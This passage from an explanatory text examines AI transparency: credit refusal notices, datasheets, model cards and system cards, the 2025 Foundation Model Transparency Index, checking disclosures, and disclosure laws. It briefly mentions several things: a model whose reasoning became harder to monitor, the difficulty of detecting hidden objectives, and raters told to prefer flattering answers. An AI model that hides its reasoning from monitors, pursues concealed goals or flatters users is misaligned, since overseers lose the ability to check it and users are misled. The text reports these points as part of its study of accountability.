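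An American refusal notice is easier to get than a European explanation, because the lender must give reasons however automated the decision was. But the notice contains less information. The refused applicant might read "missed payments" and "length of residence" without learning how much either counted or what would have changed the result. As her case showed earlier, the lender could truthfully list either missed payments or income first, depending on whom it compared her with. She can check whether the stated facts are correct, but she needs access to the model, or the help of a regulator who has it, to find out whether they were the main reasons.

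### Documents about how a model was made

None of these rights requires a lender to tell an applicant why it trained its model to predict repayment instead of profit. Developers record such choices, if at all, in documents written for customers, researchers and regulators.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on those that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why someone collected the data, whom they describe, how people labelled them, and which uses they are unsuitable for. Developers using the pneumonia records could have learned from a datasheet that hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care.

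Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, describe a trained model's intended uses and its performance, ideally broken down by group. A card for the health-care tool would have named next year's medical costs as the target. It could also have reassured readers, because the tool predicted cost fairly accurately for Black and White patients alike. Researchers can use a card to work out where to look, but the performance it reports depends on how the developer defined success.

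A system card covers a whole product, including safety tests and safeguards added around the model. It can disclose findings that are unwelcome to the developer and that outsiders would have trouble measuring themselves. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. But the developer chooses which tests to run and how to describe them, and readers usually can't repeat the tests.

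### Scoring what developers disclose

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured how much developers publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The index has 100 indicators, each a question about one piece of information. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution and use. Several concern the design choices discussed earlier, including the system prompt and the instructions given to people who produce training data.

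The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers collected public information, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. The companies fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
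| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Corporate buyers may ask more questions than consumers, but three companies are too few to establish this.

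The average score in 2025 was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition has many new indicators, for instance on how companies acquire data, and covers companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Meta, OpenAI and Amazon were scored in both years and still lost 29, 14 and 2 points, but the indicators had changed for them too. Mistral lost 37, probably partly because it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

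The clearest evidence of a decline is information that a company used to publish and no longer does. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, when it was still one of the top scorers. Wan and colleagues report other such cases. It is safe to conclude that disclosure in 2025 was low and that some companies had become more secretive, but the 17-point fall is not a reliable measure of how much more secretive they became.

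A high score also doesn't show that a model is good. A developer that told its raters to prefer flattering answers would earn a point for publishing those instructions, while one that kept better instructions private would not. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing how much water was used in training adds as much to the score as disclosing the sources of the data.

### What an outsider can check

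Outsiders can test some of what developers disclose. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and measure how often it makes mistakes about different groups. If the developer publishes the code and prompts behind an evaluation, others can repeat it. A statement about training data is much harder to check, because a finished model does not contain a list of the data it was trained on.

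The missing information can affect even results that look solid. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but 200 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right. It then answered 600 of the 800 new questions correctly, so its accuracy on unfamiliar material is 75 per cent instead of 80. A customer who knows only the headline figure cannot make this correction.

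Laws now require some of this disclosure. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation for regulators. Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. One requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used. The other, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. It also prohibits materially false statements about those risks.

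The summaries are too general to show whether a model learned from a particular person's posts or why it favours one kind of answer, though they may still help a publisher decide whether to investigate. Unlike a voluntary model card, the ban on false statements allows a developer to be penalised for an untrue report if someone discovers the truth. Discovering it is difficult, even though a regulator can demand documents and an employee can report that they are wrong. For some claims, such as the absence of hidden objectives, even full access to the model would not yet give a reliable answer.

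Developers have reasons for withholding information, some better than others. A list of data sources helps competitors and people who want to sue. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues mention, so a developer may expect disclosing its sources to be expensive. That explains the secrecy but doesn't justify it, since the people whose work is in the data have an interest in knowing. Privacy is a stronger reason, because publishing a full training set would expose any addresses, medical details and private messages in it. Test questions should also be kept secret, because a developer that can read them in advance can train its model to pass.

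In many of these cases, an outsider could inspect the information without it being made public. Developers earn credit on the index for letting a third party examine their training data, and the Court of Justice would have Dun & Bradstreet show its secrets to an authority instead of the customer. Such an inspector could compare a lender's explanations with its model, or a developer's summary with its data, and report whether they match. The applicant would then rely on the inspector's competence and independence, so she would need to know who the inspector was, what they had examined, and what they had not been allowed to see.
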